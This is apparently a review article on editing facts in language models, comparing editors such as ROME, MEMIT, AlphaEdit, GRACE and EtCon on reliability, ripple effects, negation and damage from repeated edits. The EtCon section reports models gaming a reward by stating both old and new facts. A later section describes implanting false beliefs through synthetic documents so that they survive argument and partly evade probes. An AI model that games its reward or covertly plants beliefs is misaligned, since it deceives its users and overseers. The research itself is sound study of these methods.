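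The guarantee is weaker in practice because real keys use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues count a direction as unused if its eigenvalue (a measure of how much the keys use it) is below 0.01. The guarantee also doesn't cover facts outside the sample. In the same Llama 3 test, locality fell from 89% before editing to 68% after it, though that was the best result of any editor they compared.

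Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the main scores on the original three models and then tested others. Reliability was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, but no better than chance on Gemma-2 2B (45%) and Phi-3 (49%). They suspect that AlphaEdit fails on Gemma-2 because the model has an extra normalisation step after each MLP block, which rescales the edit in a way the formula doesn't account for. Phi-3 packs its weight matrices together differently, which may make AlphaEdit compute the wrong keys.

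### Learned editors

MEND edits a model without locating where a fact is stored. Mitchell and colleagues train small networks to turn the fine-tuning gradient for a single correction into a more targeted update. The gradient for a 10,000 by 10,000 weight matrix has 100 million entries, far too many to feed into a small network. But for each token, the gradient is the product of two vectors, δuᵀ, where u is the layer's input and δ measures how the error changes with the layer's output. MEND's networks therefore need to transform only 20,000 numbers per token.

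Mitchell and colleagues train these networks on a large set of example edits. Training rewards the right answer to a reworded question and penalises any change in the answer to an unrelated one. It takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with over 10 billion parameters, and each later edit is very fast. But a new base model needs a new set of networks, and the scope of a MEND edit can be wrong. After one edit to the name of Mexico's president, the model gave the same name for the vice president.

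### External and side memories

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, argue that gradients are a poor guide to which other questions an edit should affect. Their system, SERAC, stores each edit as text. A small classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to a given question. If the highest probability is at least 50%, a second small model answers using that edit. Otherwise, the original model answers. SERAC doesn't change the original model's weights, so a developer can attach the same trained system to several models. The drawback is that the second small model, rather than the large one, has to work out what the edit implies.

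*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) puts the memory inside the model, at one layer. Each entry has a key (a hidden state from a prompt that the model got wrong), a value and a radius. If a new prompt's hidden state falls within the radius of a key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. When a new edit is near an old one with the same answer, GRACE widens the old radius. If the answers differ, it shrinks the radius so the two regions don't overlap. A larger starting radius makes edits more general but also more likely to apply to unrelated prompts.

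GRACE's memory stays small only when edits resemble one another. It used 137 keys for 1,000 question-answering edits to a small T5 model, but 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits to GPT-2 XL. The GPT-2 XL edits replaced false sentences in biographies that GPT-3 had written, and each correction was a different sentence. In models that write text, GRACE replaces the hidden state of only the last prompt token, which may help explain why it performed so badly when Yang and colleagues let models write their own answers.

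*WISE* (2024) trains a copy of one layer's MLP weights on the edits and keeps the original weights. A routing rule compares how strongly an input activates the two versions and uses the copy only if the difference is large. For long runs of edits, a developer can merge the edits into one copy to save memory, or keep several copies and route each input to one of them.

All three systems leave the old fact in the original weights, so they can't remove hazardous knowledge from an open-weight model, since anyone can detach the memory.

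### What each method stores and costs

Plain fine-tuning of one or a few chosen layers is the simplest editing method. The developer trains those layers on the new answer until the model gives it. The usual problem is that the edit also changes answers about similar subjects, as the CounterFact scores above show. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, a form of fine-tuning matched or beat ROME on two of three models.

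| Editor | What an edit changes or adds | Needed before the first edit | Extra work on each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights of the chosen layers | Nothing | None |
| ROME | W_out in one layer | Key statistics for that layer | None |
| MEMIT | W_out in several layers | Key statistics for each layer | None |
| AlphaEdit | W_out in several layers | Key statistics and a projection for each layer | None |
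| MEND | MLP weights in the last few layers | Networks trained for that model | None |
| SERAC | A line of text in a store | A trained classifier and a second model | Comparison with every stored edit |
| GRACE | A key, a value and a radius at one layer | Nothing | Search through the keys |
| WISE | Weights in a copy of one layer | The copy | A routing check |

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues timed 10,000 edits to GPT-J. MEND took 98 seconds, fine-tuning 29 minutes, MEMIT 7.4 hours and ROME 12.3 hours. Even ROME took less than five seconds per fact, which is very little time compared with retraining. MEMIT could be much faster, because it spends most of its time finding the new values, which could be done in parallel.

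### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

Locate-then-edit methods are based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. If that were true, advances in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, would make models easier to correct.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the assumption one fact at a time. They used causal tracing to measure how much each layer of GPT-J contributed to each of 652 facts that the model got right. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

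Tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well editing that layer would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

Those last figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of success, a second model and a second dataset. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty of room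 for tracing to help, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped most on an artificial task that copied the noisy inputs used in causal tracing, and knowing where a fact was did not help to erase it.

Their explanation is that information builds up over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what the model gathers at others. Many layers could store a given fact, and some of them do. In the original ROME paper, Meng and colleagues had already made a similar conjecture, that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact to layer 16 would be no reason to edit it there.

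Later work mostly supports Hase and colleagues. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on how the prompt was worded, which gives an editor little guidance on which layer to change. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98, but in Dream the correlation was 0.33. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the tracing method wasn't the cause of the mismatch in Dream.

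Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, usually by averaging over many facts to find a good range for a whole model. For *Moir* (2026), an editor tested on several recent models, the average effect peaked at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 11 in OLMo2-7B. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared layers chosen by tracing with the last three layers. Reliability was similar, at 95.2% with tracing and 94.8% with the last three. Tracing raised the score on a stricter test of generality from 70.9% to 75.0%, but lowered the matching locality score from 19.8% to 17.4%.

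Interpretability has helped editing, but less directly than the name "locate-then-edit" implies. The idea of treating the MLP matrix as a memory came from interpretability, as did the focus on the last token of the subject, where ROME works best. To choose a layer, a developer would do better to try edits at each layer on a sample of facts and keep the layer that works than to rely on interpretability.

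The results also count against a common way of checking interpretability claims, in which researchers change a component and treat the new behaviour as proof that they found where a fact is stored. An edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't store the fact, so a changed answer is also weak evidence that the old information is gone.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns short factual statements. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that researchers chose facts largely because they are easy to specify and score, and that other kinds of learning may be arranged differently within a model. There are signs of this even for mathematical and scientific rules, which are close to facts. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced such rules in GPT-J. It found that formulas and verbal descriptions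 had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, while worked examples of the same rules had theirs in layers 13 to 15. Its editing method changes both groups of layers because editing the formula alone might leave the model applying the old rule.

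## Does an edited model draw the right consequences from a new fact?

Suppose ROME has edited a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The model should then also place the tower in France, give its local time as nine hours ahead of Seattle's, and give French as the language most people nearby speak. It should move the tower's restaurant to Paris too, but leave the tower's height unchanged. The edit request includes none of these ripple effects, so the model has to derive them from information it already stores.

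A model could produce the tower's country in two ways. It might retrieve the city first and then the city's country, in which case editing the city should also change the country. Or training might have stored the country as a separate fact, which the edit doesn't change. Researchers can't tell which of these happens from the edited answer, so they have to test the consequences directly.

### RippleEdits and MQuAKE

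Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, define the ripple effect of an edit (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*) as the set of triples that a model must add, change or delete to stay consistent with the edit. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 4,000 edits with roughly 19 to 27 test questions each. The questions are of six kinds, and all are within two steps of the edited fact. Half the edits are facts that had recently been added to the database Wikidata, and the other half are deliberately false. In the paper's main example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

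| Kind of question | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | The siblings of Prince Roger Nelson include Carminowe |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
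| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before |

Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had worked, and asked only questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy across four models. Those averages include the easy alias questions, on which accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. Logical generalisation was much harder, especially for well-known subjects, which have more connected facts to update. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical generalisation was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

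When LLaMA failed a related question after a ROME edit, the edit had usually disturbed the related fact without correcting it. LLaMA gave the original answer in only 20.5% of these failures, something like "unknown" in 45%, and another wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest.

The best results came from starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the model's weights. On LLaMA, this beat ROME by an average of 29 points. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability can't explain most of ROME's failures.

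*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains. For example, if an edit changes who the British prime minister is, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025) describes one subset, which has 1,000 cases each of two, three and four steps ("hops"), with three wordings of every question. After ROME edits, GPT-J recalled 88.3% of the new facts but answered only 7.4% of the multi-hop questions correctly. Before editing, it had answered 40.5% correctly from the old facts. MeLLo, which keeps the edits in an outside memory, did better.

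The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The benchmark's developers corrected its test subset in September 2024, and Zhong, Lu and colleagues argue in *MQuAKE-Remastered* that multi-hop editing can make progress only with more reliable evaluations. But a fall from 40.5% to 7.4% is too large for a few bad questions to explain.

### Gradient similarity

Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, propose that an edit spreads to the facts that share weights with the edited one, whether or not they follow from it logically. Let q_x and a_x be the question and original answer for the edited fact, and q_y and a_y those for a related fact. Their measure is

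GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇_θ P(a_x | q_x), ∇_θ P(a_y | q_y) )

where θ is the model's weights. Each gradient lists how much a small increase in each weight would raise the probability of the answer. If an editor moves the weights a small distance ε along the first gradient, the probability of the second answer changes by about ε times the dot product of the two gradients. So facts with similar gradients should move together, and facts with a similarity near zero should hardly affect each other.

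Qin and colleagues tested GradSim, the similarity between the gradients of an edited fact and a related fact, using ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. Its correlation with how well related facts followed the edit was as high as 0.85. GradSim also fits some odd mistakes. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a Syrian citizen, models answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, and the gradient for that answer was much closer to the edit's gradient than the one for "Arabic" was. In a bilingual model, edits made in English or Chinese rarely carried over to the other language, and GradSim between the English and Chinese versions of a fact was mostly near zero.

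Shared weights may not be the whole explanation. The results fell into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues think are successful and failed edits, and the gap between the clusters may account for much of the correlation. GradSim also showed no significant correlation with changes to facts that should have stayed the same, as it should if sharing weights were enough to make two facts change together. And because the formula compares the two original answers, a high value suggests that the old related answer will weaken, but doesn't show that the right one will replace it. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

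Their results on negation fit the theory least well. After the same edit, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The paper's abstract links all its failure cases to very low similarity, but here the similarity was very high. The plain and negated facts seem to share many weights, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other.

### The negation and fact-checking tests

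In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of negation. They used nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of four datasets, they made 2,000 edits to a model in batches of 100.

One edit changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. Liu and colleagues made each edit in a plain form ("is English") and a negated form ("is not English"), and tested each form with a plain and a negated prompt. They counted how often the model produced exactly the edited word. A model that handled "not" correctly would produce "English" when the edit and the prompt were both plain or both negated, and avoid it otherwise. These are the results for MEMIT on Llama-3, in per cent.

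| Dataset | Plain edit, plain prompt (should be high) | Plain edit, negated prompt (should be low) | Negated edit, negated prompt (should be high) | Negated edit, plain prompt (should be low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| WikiCounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

The other eight editors did about the same. The failure looks even worse on the lenient test that compares probabilities. For MEMIT on Qwen with CounterFact, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98.0% of plain prompts and 95.7% of negated ones. The model produced the new answer for 93.4% of plain prompts and 72.2% of negated ones.

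Liu and colleagues' conclusion that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong for WikiCounterFact. On that dataset, the models produced the edited word for only 2% to 15% of negated prompts, although the rate was still 62% to 87% under the lenient test.

For the fact-checking test, they turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and asked the edited model whether it was true or false. When MEMIT was used to make edits from the CounterFact dataset, Qwen produced the new answer for 93.4% of edits but judged only 37.3% of the statements true. For Llama-3, the figures were 98.2% and 64.6%. The fact-checking score was lower than the ordinary one in 67 of the 72 combinations of editor, dataset and model.

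Liu and colleagues compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. An editor also searches for a small change that produces a chosen output. Its objective specifies when to output "English" but includes no examples of when not to. Liu and colleagues argue that this makes the editor more likely to find a shortcut from "Darrieux" to "English" that bypasses the meaning of the sentence.

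### Is a shortcut the right explanation?

A simpler explanation for the negation results is that these editors intervene at the last token of the subject's name. The models in this test process text from left to right, so the hidden state at "Darrieux" is identical whether "is" or "is not" comes next, and the edit makes the same change in both prompts. Only the later layers can apply the "not", and the editors leave those layers unchanged. The same explanation applies to the negated edits. The editor searches for a value at "Darrieux" that makes the model output "English" after "is not", and the model then uses the same value when it processes the plain prompt.

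It then matters how well the later layers handle "not" for unedited facts, but Liu and colleagues' negation results don't include the unedited models. If an unedited Llama-3 completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" about 70% of the time, the edited fact would be behaving like any other. Qin and colleagues' finding that plain and negated facts are entangled makes this a serious possibility. The prompt is also strange, because almost any language would be a correct completion, and in ordinary writing the word after "is not" is often the answer readers might have expected.

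Negation can't explain the fact-checking results, but other factors complicate them. Liu and colleagues excluded statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, since those don't show that the edit worked. Statements whose label changed from true to false still counted as failures, which lowers the score by an unknown amount. The models had also received 2,000 edits by then, so general damage may have contributed. The longer prompt probably matters less. When Yang and colleagues added a task instruction before each question, MEMIT's reliability on Llama-3 fell only from 96.5% to 90.7% under teacher forcing.

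RippleEdits contains better evidence for Liu and colleagues' main idea than the negation test does. Its relation specificity test covers other facts about the subject, such as Prince's mother after an edit to his siblings. Cohen and colleagues used only questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, which gives the test a baseline that the negation test lacks. After ROME edits, GPT-2 answered only 37.6% of these questions correctly. This suggests that these editors tie the new answer too strongly to the subject and too weakly to the relation, as when a model gives "Syria" as DiCaprio's language.

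Liu and colleagues tested one family of editors and deliberately left out methods that store new facts in an outside memory, so their results are not enough to show that the field's progress is "illusory", as they claim. They also did not run an easy control, which would be to give an unedited model the negated prompts for facts it already has and compare the results with those for edited facts.

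### Free generation and edit-then-consolidate training

Yang and colleagues found a large drop in reliability when edited models wrote their own answers, but their controlled tests on Llama-3-8B suggest that this came mostly from letting the model decide when to stop, not from a failure to learn the new facts. On 3,000 questions, they let the model write freely but cut its answer off at the length of the correct one. Reliability was 95.4% for ROME, 88.6% for MEMIT and 100% for fine-tuning. MEMIT's score was less than four points lower than under teacher forcing. When the model decided for itself when to stop, the three scores fell to 47.8%, 46.1% and 20.2%.

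Most of the drop therefore came from what the models wrote after the right answer. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one gave the requested "April 1st" and then added that it "ends at noon on April 2nd". Others kept repeating the answer or changed the subject. The editors had optimised only for the words of the answer. Adding a task instruction to the question raised fine-tuning's score from 20.2% to 52.8%, but no editor scored above 56%.

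Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, address this problem by adding a second stage of training after the edit. In the first stage, the unedited model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the editor replaces the final answer with the new one. The editor then fine-tunes a few MLP layers on the result, limiting how far each token's probability can move. The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete answers to each question, and the training rewards those that are correct, properly formatted, free of extra text and consistent with their own reasoning.

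Li and colleagues made 1,000 edits in sequence and let the models write freely. On QAEdit, a set of ordinary quiz questions that Yang and colleagues assembled, EtCon reached 75.1% reliability with Qwen2.5-7B, while the next best editor reached 14.6%. With Llama-3-8B, EtCon reached 70.7%, followed by fine-tuning at 34.1%.

The second stage also helps other editing methods. On ZsRE with Llama-3, it raised fine-tuning's score from 16.6% to 62.9% and AlphaEdit's from 18.7% to 50.4%. It achieved only 5.2% on an unedited model. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the first stage stores the fact and the second makes the model use it. That seems plausible, though the first stage alone gave only 3.3% reliability on CounterFact, compared with 67.1% after both stages.

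The reward also had to penalize extra text. Without that penalty, models learned to give both the old and the new fact to raise their score, and generality fell from 53.4% to 22.4%. Adding a round of reinforcement learning also makes editing slower and more compute-intensive, which takes away some of its original appeal.

EtCon's answers to multi-hop questions from MQuAKE improved less. The table shows the percentage of questions that Li and colleagues' models answered correctly, judged against the old facts for the unedited model and the new facts for the others.

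| Model | Edited fact itself | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | not applicable | 69.1 | 36.2 | 85.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 19.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 20.4 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| EtCon | 54.1 | 24.2 | 14.6 | 33.3 |

A rough calculation separates edits that didn't take from edits that took but didn't spread. If new facts carried through as well as old ones, a model that recalled 54.1% of its edits should answer about 54.1% as many multi-hop questions as the unedited model:

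0.541 × 69.1 ≈ 37, 0.541 × 36.2 ≈ 20, 0.541 × 85.4 ≈ 46

EtCon's actual scores are between 65% and 75% of these predictions. In the original MQuAKE test, the same calculation predicts 36% for ROME, but ROME scored 7.4%, about a fifth of that. This suggests progress, although the two tests used different models, numbers of edits and scoring, and some of the original questions depended on several edits. The assumption behind the calculation is also doubtful. Another editor in Li and colleagues' comparison answered 12.0% of two-hop questions but recalled only 9.3% of its edits, so models must sometimes reach the right answer without recalling the edit.

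Recent RippleEdits scores are hard to compare for a different reason. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* applied 100 edits about popular subjects to each of several models. The diffusion models' scores on the six kinds of question fell within or above the range set by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. But the scores cover only the edits that worked, and the number of those ranged from 18 to 99 depending on the condition. An editor that succeeded only on the easiest edits could therefore score very well on ripple effects.

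### Facts taught through synthetic documents

A developer can also teach a model a new fact by training it on many documents that take the fact for granted, which is closer to how the model learned its existing facts. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with AlphaEdit and with persuasive system prompts. They put 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, they gave a language model a description of a world in which the fact is true and had it write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and marked the synthetic documents with a tag, because otherwise the model brought up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

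Slocum and colleagues measured "belief depth", or how far an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pre-training. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see whether the model applied it in other tasks, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Models trained on the documents and models given the system prompt both used the false temperature in such tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed, even though the researchers had broken each story into single-sentence edits to suit it.

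The system prompts stopped working under pressure, but the effects of training on the documents lasted. When Slocum and colleagues told the trained model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and asked it to reason from first principles, it used the false facts only slightly less. It also kept to them when another model argued with it for four turns. In a separate test with the reasoning model Qwen3-32B, thinking for up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

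The method was less reliable for facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a passage.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states, to tell true statements from false ones. For most of the facts taught through documents, the probes classified the new version as true and the original as false. A stricter probe, trained to catch implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model, caught most of them but missed all the false claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of five about plausible earlier events. Detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model holds it only superficially, because the probe may pick up quirks of the documents, which used more words expressing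 surprise than ordinary web text does.

These are the best results on consequences described here, and they are good news for developers because most real corrections are plausible updates. But the comparison with AlphaEdit is not entirely fair, because the description the documents are based on already includes some of the fact's implications, which the other editors leave the model to infer. The unusual tasks show that the model also draws consequences its documents don't state. For example, the model taught a new law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

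### When the right consequences are undefined

Slocum and colleagues wrote detailed descriptions partly because a bare fact often doesn't settle its consequences. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might have a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is a problem for the whole field. Editing is a version of belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and philosophers have no agreed general answer.

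A new fact doesn't always determine what else should change. If an edit makes Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau compatriots, they might both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is no single right answer to where the prime minister lives instead. Other consequences are matters of degree. Learning that an animal is a vertebrate should change one's estimate of whether it is venomous, but it is hard to say by how much. The right consequences also depend on the model's other beliefs, so two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same new fact.

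If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, the tower's new country and time zone follow from the edit, but its history doesn't. Either somebody moved it there, or it was always there and Seattle held its 1962 World's Fair without it. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit request normally comes with no source, evidence or context that would help to decide which is true.

They also question whether a language model has one set of beliefs to revise, since it may express the views of different characters in different contexts. This matters when testing an edit. The model with the inverse cube law edit used the law in one task and rejected it in another, so a tester who tried only one of those tasks would have reached the wrong conclusion about the edit.

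Hase and colleagues trained language models from scratch on sentences generated from Wikidata and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model gives the exact probability that each related statement should have after an edit, so the test has definite answers. The edited language models consistently gave related statements different probabilities from the correct ones.

The objection therefore doesn't excuse most of the failures in RippleEdits and MQuAKE, which test consequences that follow from short chains of recorded facts. It applies mainly to invented facts, which researchers like to use because the model can't already have learned them. When an edit corrects a real fact, the developer can usually look up what follows from it, such as who the new British prime minister is married to.

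## What does an edit damage, and can it be undone?

An edit that makes a model say the Space Needle is in Paris can also make it worse at unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic. This happens partly because every input passes through the same weights, so the edit shifts the outputs for other inputs whose keys overlap with the edited fact's key. Each shift is usually tiny, so researchers have tried to explain how small shifts can make a model lose whole abilities.

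### Representation shattering

Language models often arrange related concepts in regular shapes. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the hidden states for the twelve months form a ring. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (*Representation Shattering in Transformers*, 2024) propose that an edit distorts such a shape to fit the new fact, which spoils other answers that depend on the shape. They call this representation shattering.

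To test the idea, they built a small world of 2,048 numbered entities, arranged in three separate random rings, in which they knew every fact. Each fact states which entity is one, two, three or four places from another, in either direction around a ring. They trained a two-layer transformer from scratch on random walks through these facts. It recalled 94% to 99% of them and did about as well on relations it had to infer, such as an anticlockwise neighbour from a clockwise one. Its hidden states also formed rings.

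To measure the damage, they list the distances between the hidden states of every pair of entities in a matrix D, and compute

distortion = ‖D_after − D_before‖ / ‖D_before‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then used ROME to insert false facts that moved an answer one to four places around its ring. These are the average effects on a ring that the editor was supposed to leave alone.

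| Places moved | Change in recall (percentage points) | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 | −66.7 | 20.8 |
| 3 | −75.5 | 25.3 |
| 4 | −75.4 | 27.3 |

At least some of the damage comes from the editing method, not from contradictions between the new fact and the old ones. Nishi and colleagues also used ROME to correct facts the model had learned wrongly, and recall still fell by about 22 points on average. The edits that distorted the rings most also did the most harm (r² = 0.905).

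A 67-point loss from one edit is better evidence about tiny models than about large ones, where a single edit seldom changes a benchmark score noticeably. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers therefore used MEMIT to make 36 edits in batches of four. Each edit trained in a wrong answer to the question of which month comes eight, nine or ten months after a given month, such as August instead of September for eight months after January. In separate runs, the answers were wrong by one, two or three months. The larger the error, the more distorted the ring of months became and the lower the model scored on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning test. Results for Mamba were similar.

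Nishi and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the distortion causes the loss, and the size of the error could be driving both. It is also unclear why distorting the ring of months would hurt answers about law or history. Perhaps MEMIT disturbs many shapes at once, and the researchers looked only at the months.

### Small changes in weak directions

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer a more general explanation. A model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, which they call dimensional collapse. They collect n hidden states at one layer and find the layer's principal directions, each with a singular value σₖ that measures how much the states vary along it. If an edit shifts a hidden state by cₖ along direction k, the relative change is

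Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

An Rₖ above 1 means the shift is larger than the typical variation in that direction. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, the largest singular value is about 505 and the smallest is 0.00012, so the same shift is about four million times larger, in relative terms, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often pushed Rₖ above 1 in many directions. If later edits push the same way, Rₖ grows in proportion to the number of edits.

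The formula is close to a definition, so the open question is whether the model relies on its weak directions. If a direction carries no useful information, a huge relative change there is harmless, and Ren and colleagues accept that a large Rₖ doesn't by itself imply failure. Their evidence for a link is that larger values of Rₖ went with worse scores as edits accumulated. For ROME, the rank correlations with four scores were between −0.86 and −0.91. But damage and distortion both tend to grow with the number of edits, so almost any measure of total change would correlate with the scores. For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was significant. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems about right.

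### From gradual decline to collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, published an early study of repeated edits. They applied up to 1,000 CounterFact edits, one after another, to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and repeated this with four different sets of facts. With ROME, the decline had two phases. In the first, nearly every new edit worked, but the model slowly forgot earlier edits, changed its answers about similar subjects and got worse at four ordinary language tasks.

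Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, one edit disabled the model. It forgot almost everything the researchers had taught it, could no longer do any of the four tasks and could no longer be edited. On average, these disabling edits moved the weights of the edited layer about 400 times as far as normal edits did. With MEND, the model lost its earlier edits almost at once, while with fine-tuning it declined steadily.

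Some newer editors last longer. Ren and colleagues tested nine editors that change a model's weights or add new ones. The edited models wrote their own answers, and a larger model graded them. Ren and colleagues also tested two methods that use an outside memory. One of these, SCR, stores new facts as text and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. The table shows some of the results on ZsRE, in per cent, for a reasoning model (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B). "Consequences" covers aliases, reversed relations and other facts that follow from the edit.

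| Method | Reliability, single edit | Reliability, many edits | Locality, many edits | Consequences, many edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 38.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

SCR beat every editor that changes weights, on this model and the others. In the locality column, the unedited model scores only 15.5%, so the test evidently counts correct answers instead of unchanged ones. AlphaEdit roughly halved that score, to 8%, which is bad but much less bad than if 8% were the share of answers left unchanged.

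SCR's large lead on consequences fits the earlier finding from RippleEdits that models reason better from a fact in the prompt than from one edited into their weights. Adding a fact to SCR's store is also quicker than editing weights, but every answer takes longer because the system has to search the store and the model has to read a longer prompt.

Ren and colleagues conclude that editing weights consistently damages a model's core capabilities, but their results for AlphaEdit are an exception. On a set of mathematical and general reasoning tests, ROME lowered the reasoning model's average score by 2.7 points after 10 edits and to almost zero after 100. MEND reduced the score to zero within 10 edits. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, the model did about as well as before, and slightly better on some tests.

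### A hundred thousand edits at once

*Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the damage comes from the order of training. Editing researchers usually fine-tune a model on one fact until the model has learned it, then move on to the next and never return. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times. When the team switched one fine-tuning editor to the ordinary order, its reliability on 1,000 ZsRE facts rose from 75.3% to 99.7% with Llama 3 8B. With the old order, the model retained only about half of the first 200 facts after learning the last 200.

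Changing the order did less for general abilities. The model's average on five standard benchmarks was 57.3% before editing, 28.3% after training in the old order and 39.3% after training in the new one. Computing each update from a batch of facts instead of a single fact removed most of the remaining loss. The researchers also compared 160 places in Llama 3 to make the change. Nearly all of them gave almost perfect reliability, but changing only W_out in one of the later layers did the least harm to other abilities.

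The resulting method, LocFT-BF, reached 99.0% reliability on 3,000 ZsRE facts with Llama 3 and left the benchmark average at 57.0%. The largest test put 100,000 facts into Qwen2.5-72B. Reliability was 99.8%, generality was 57.6%, and the benchmark average fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%.

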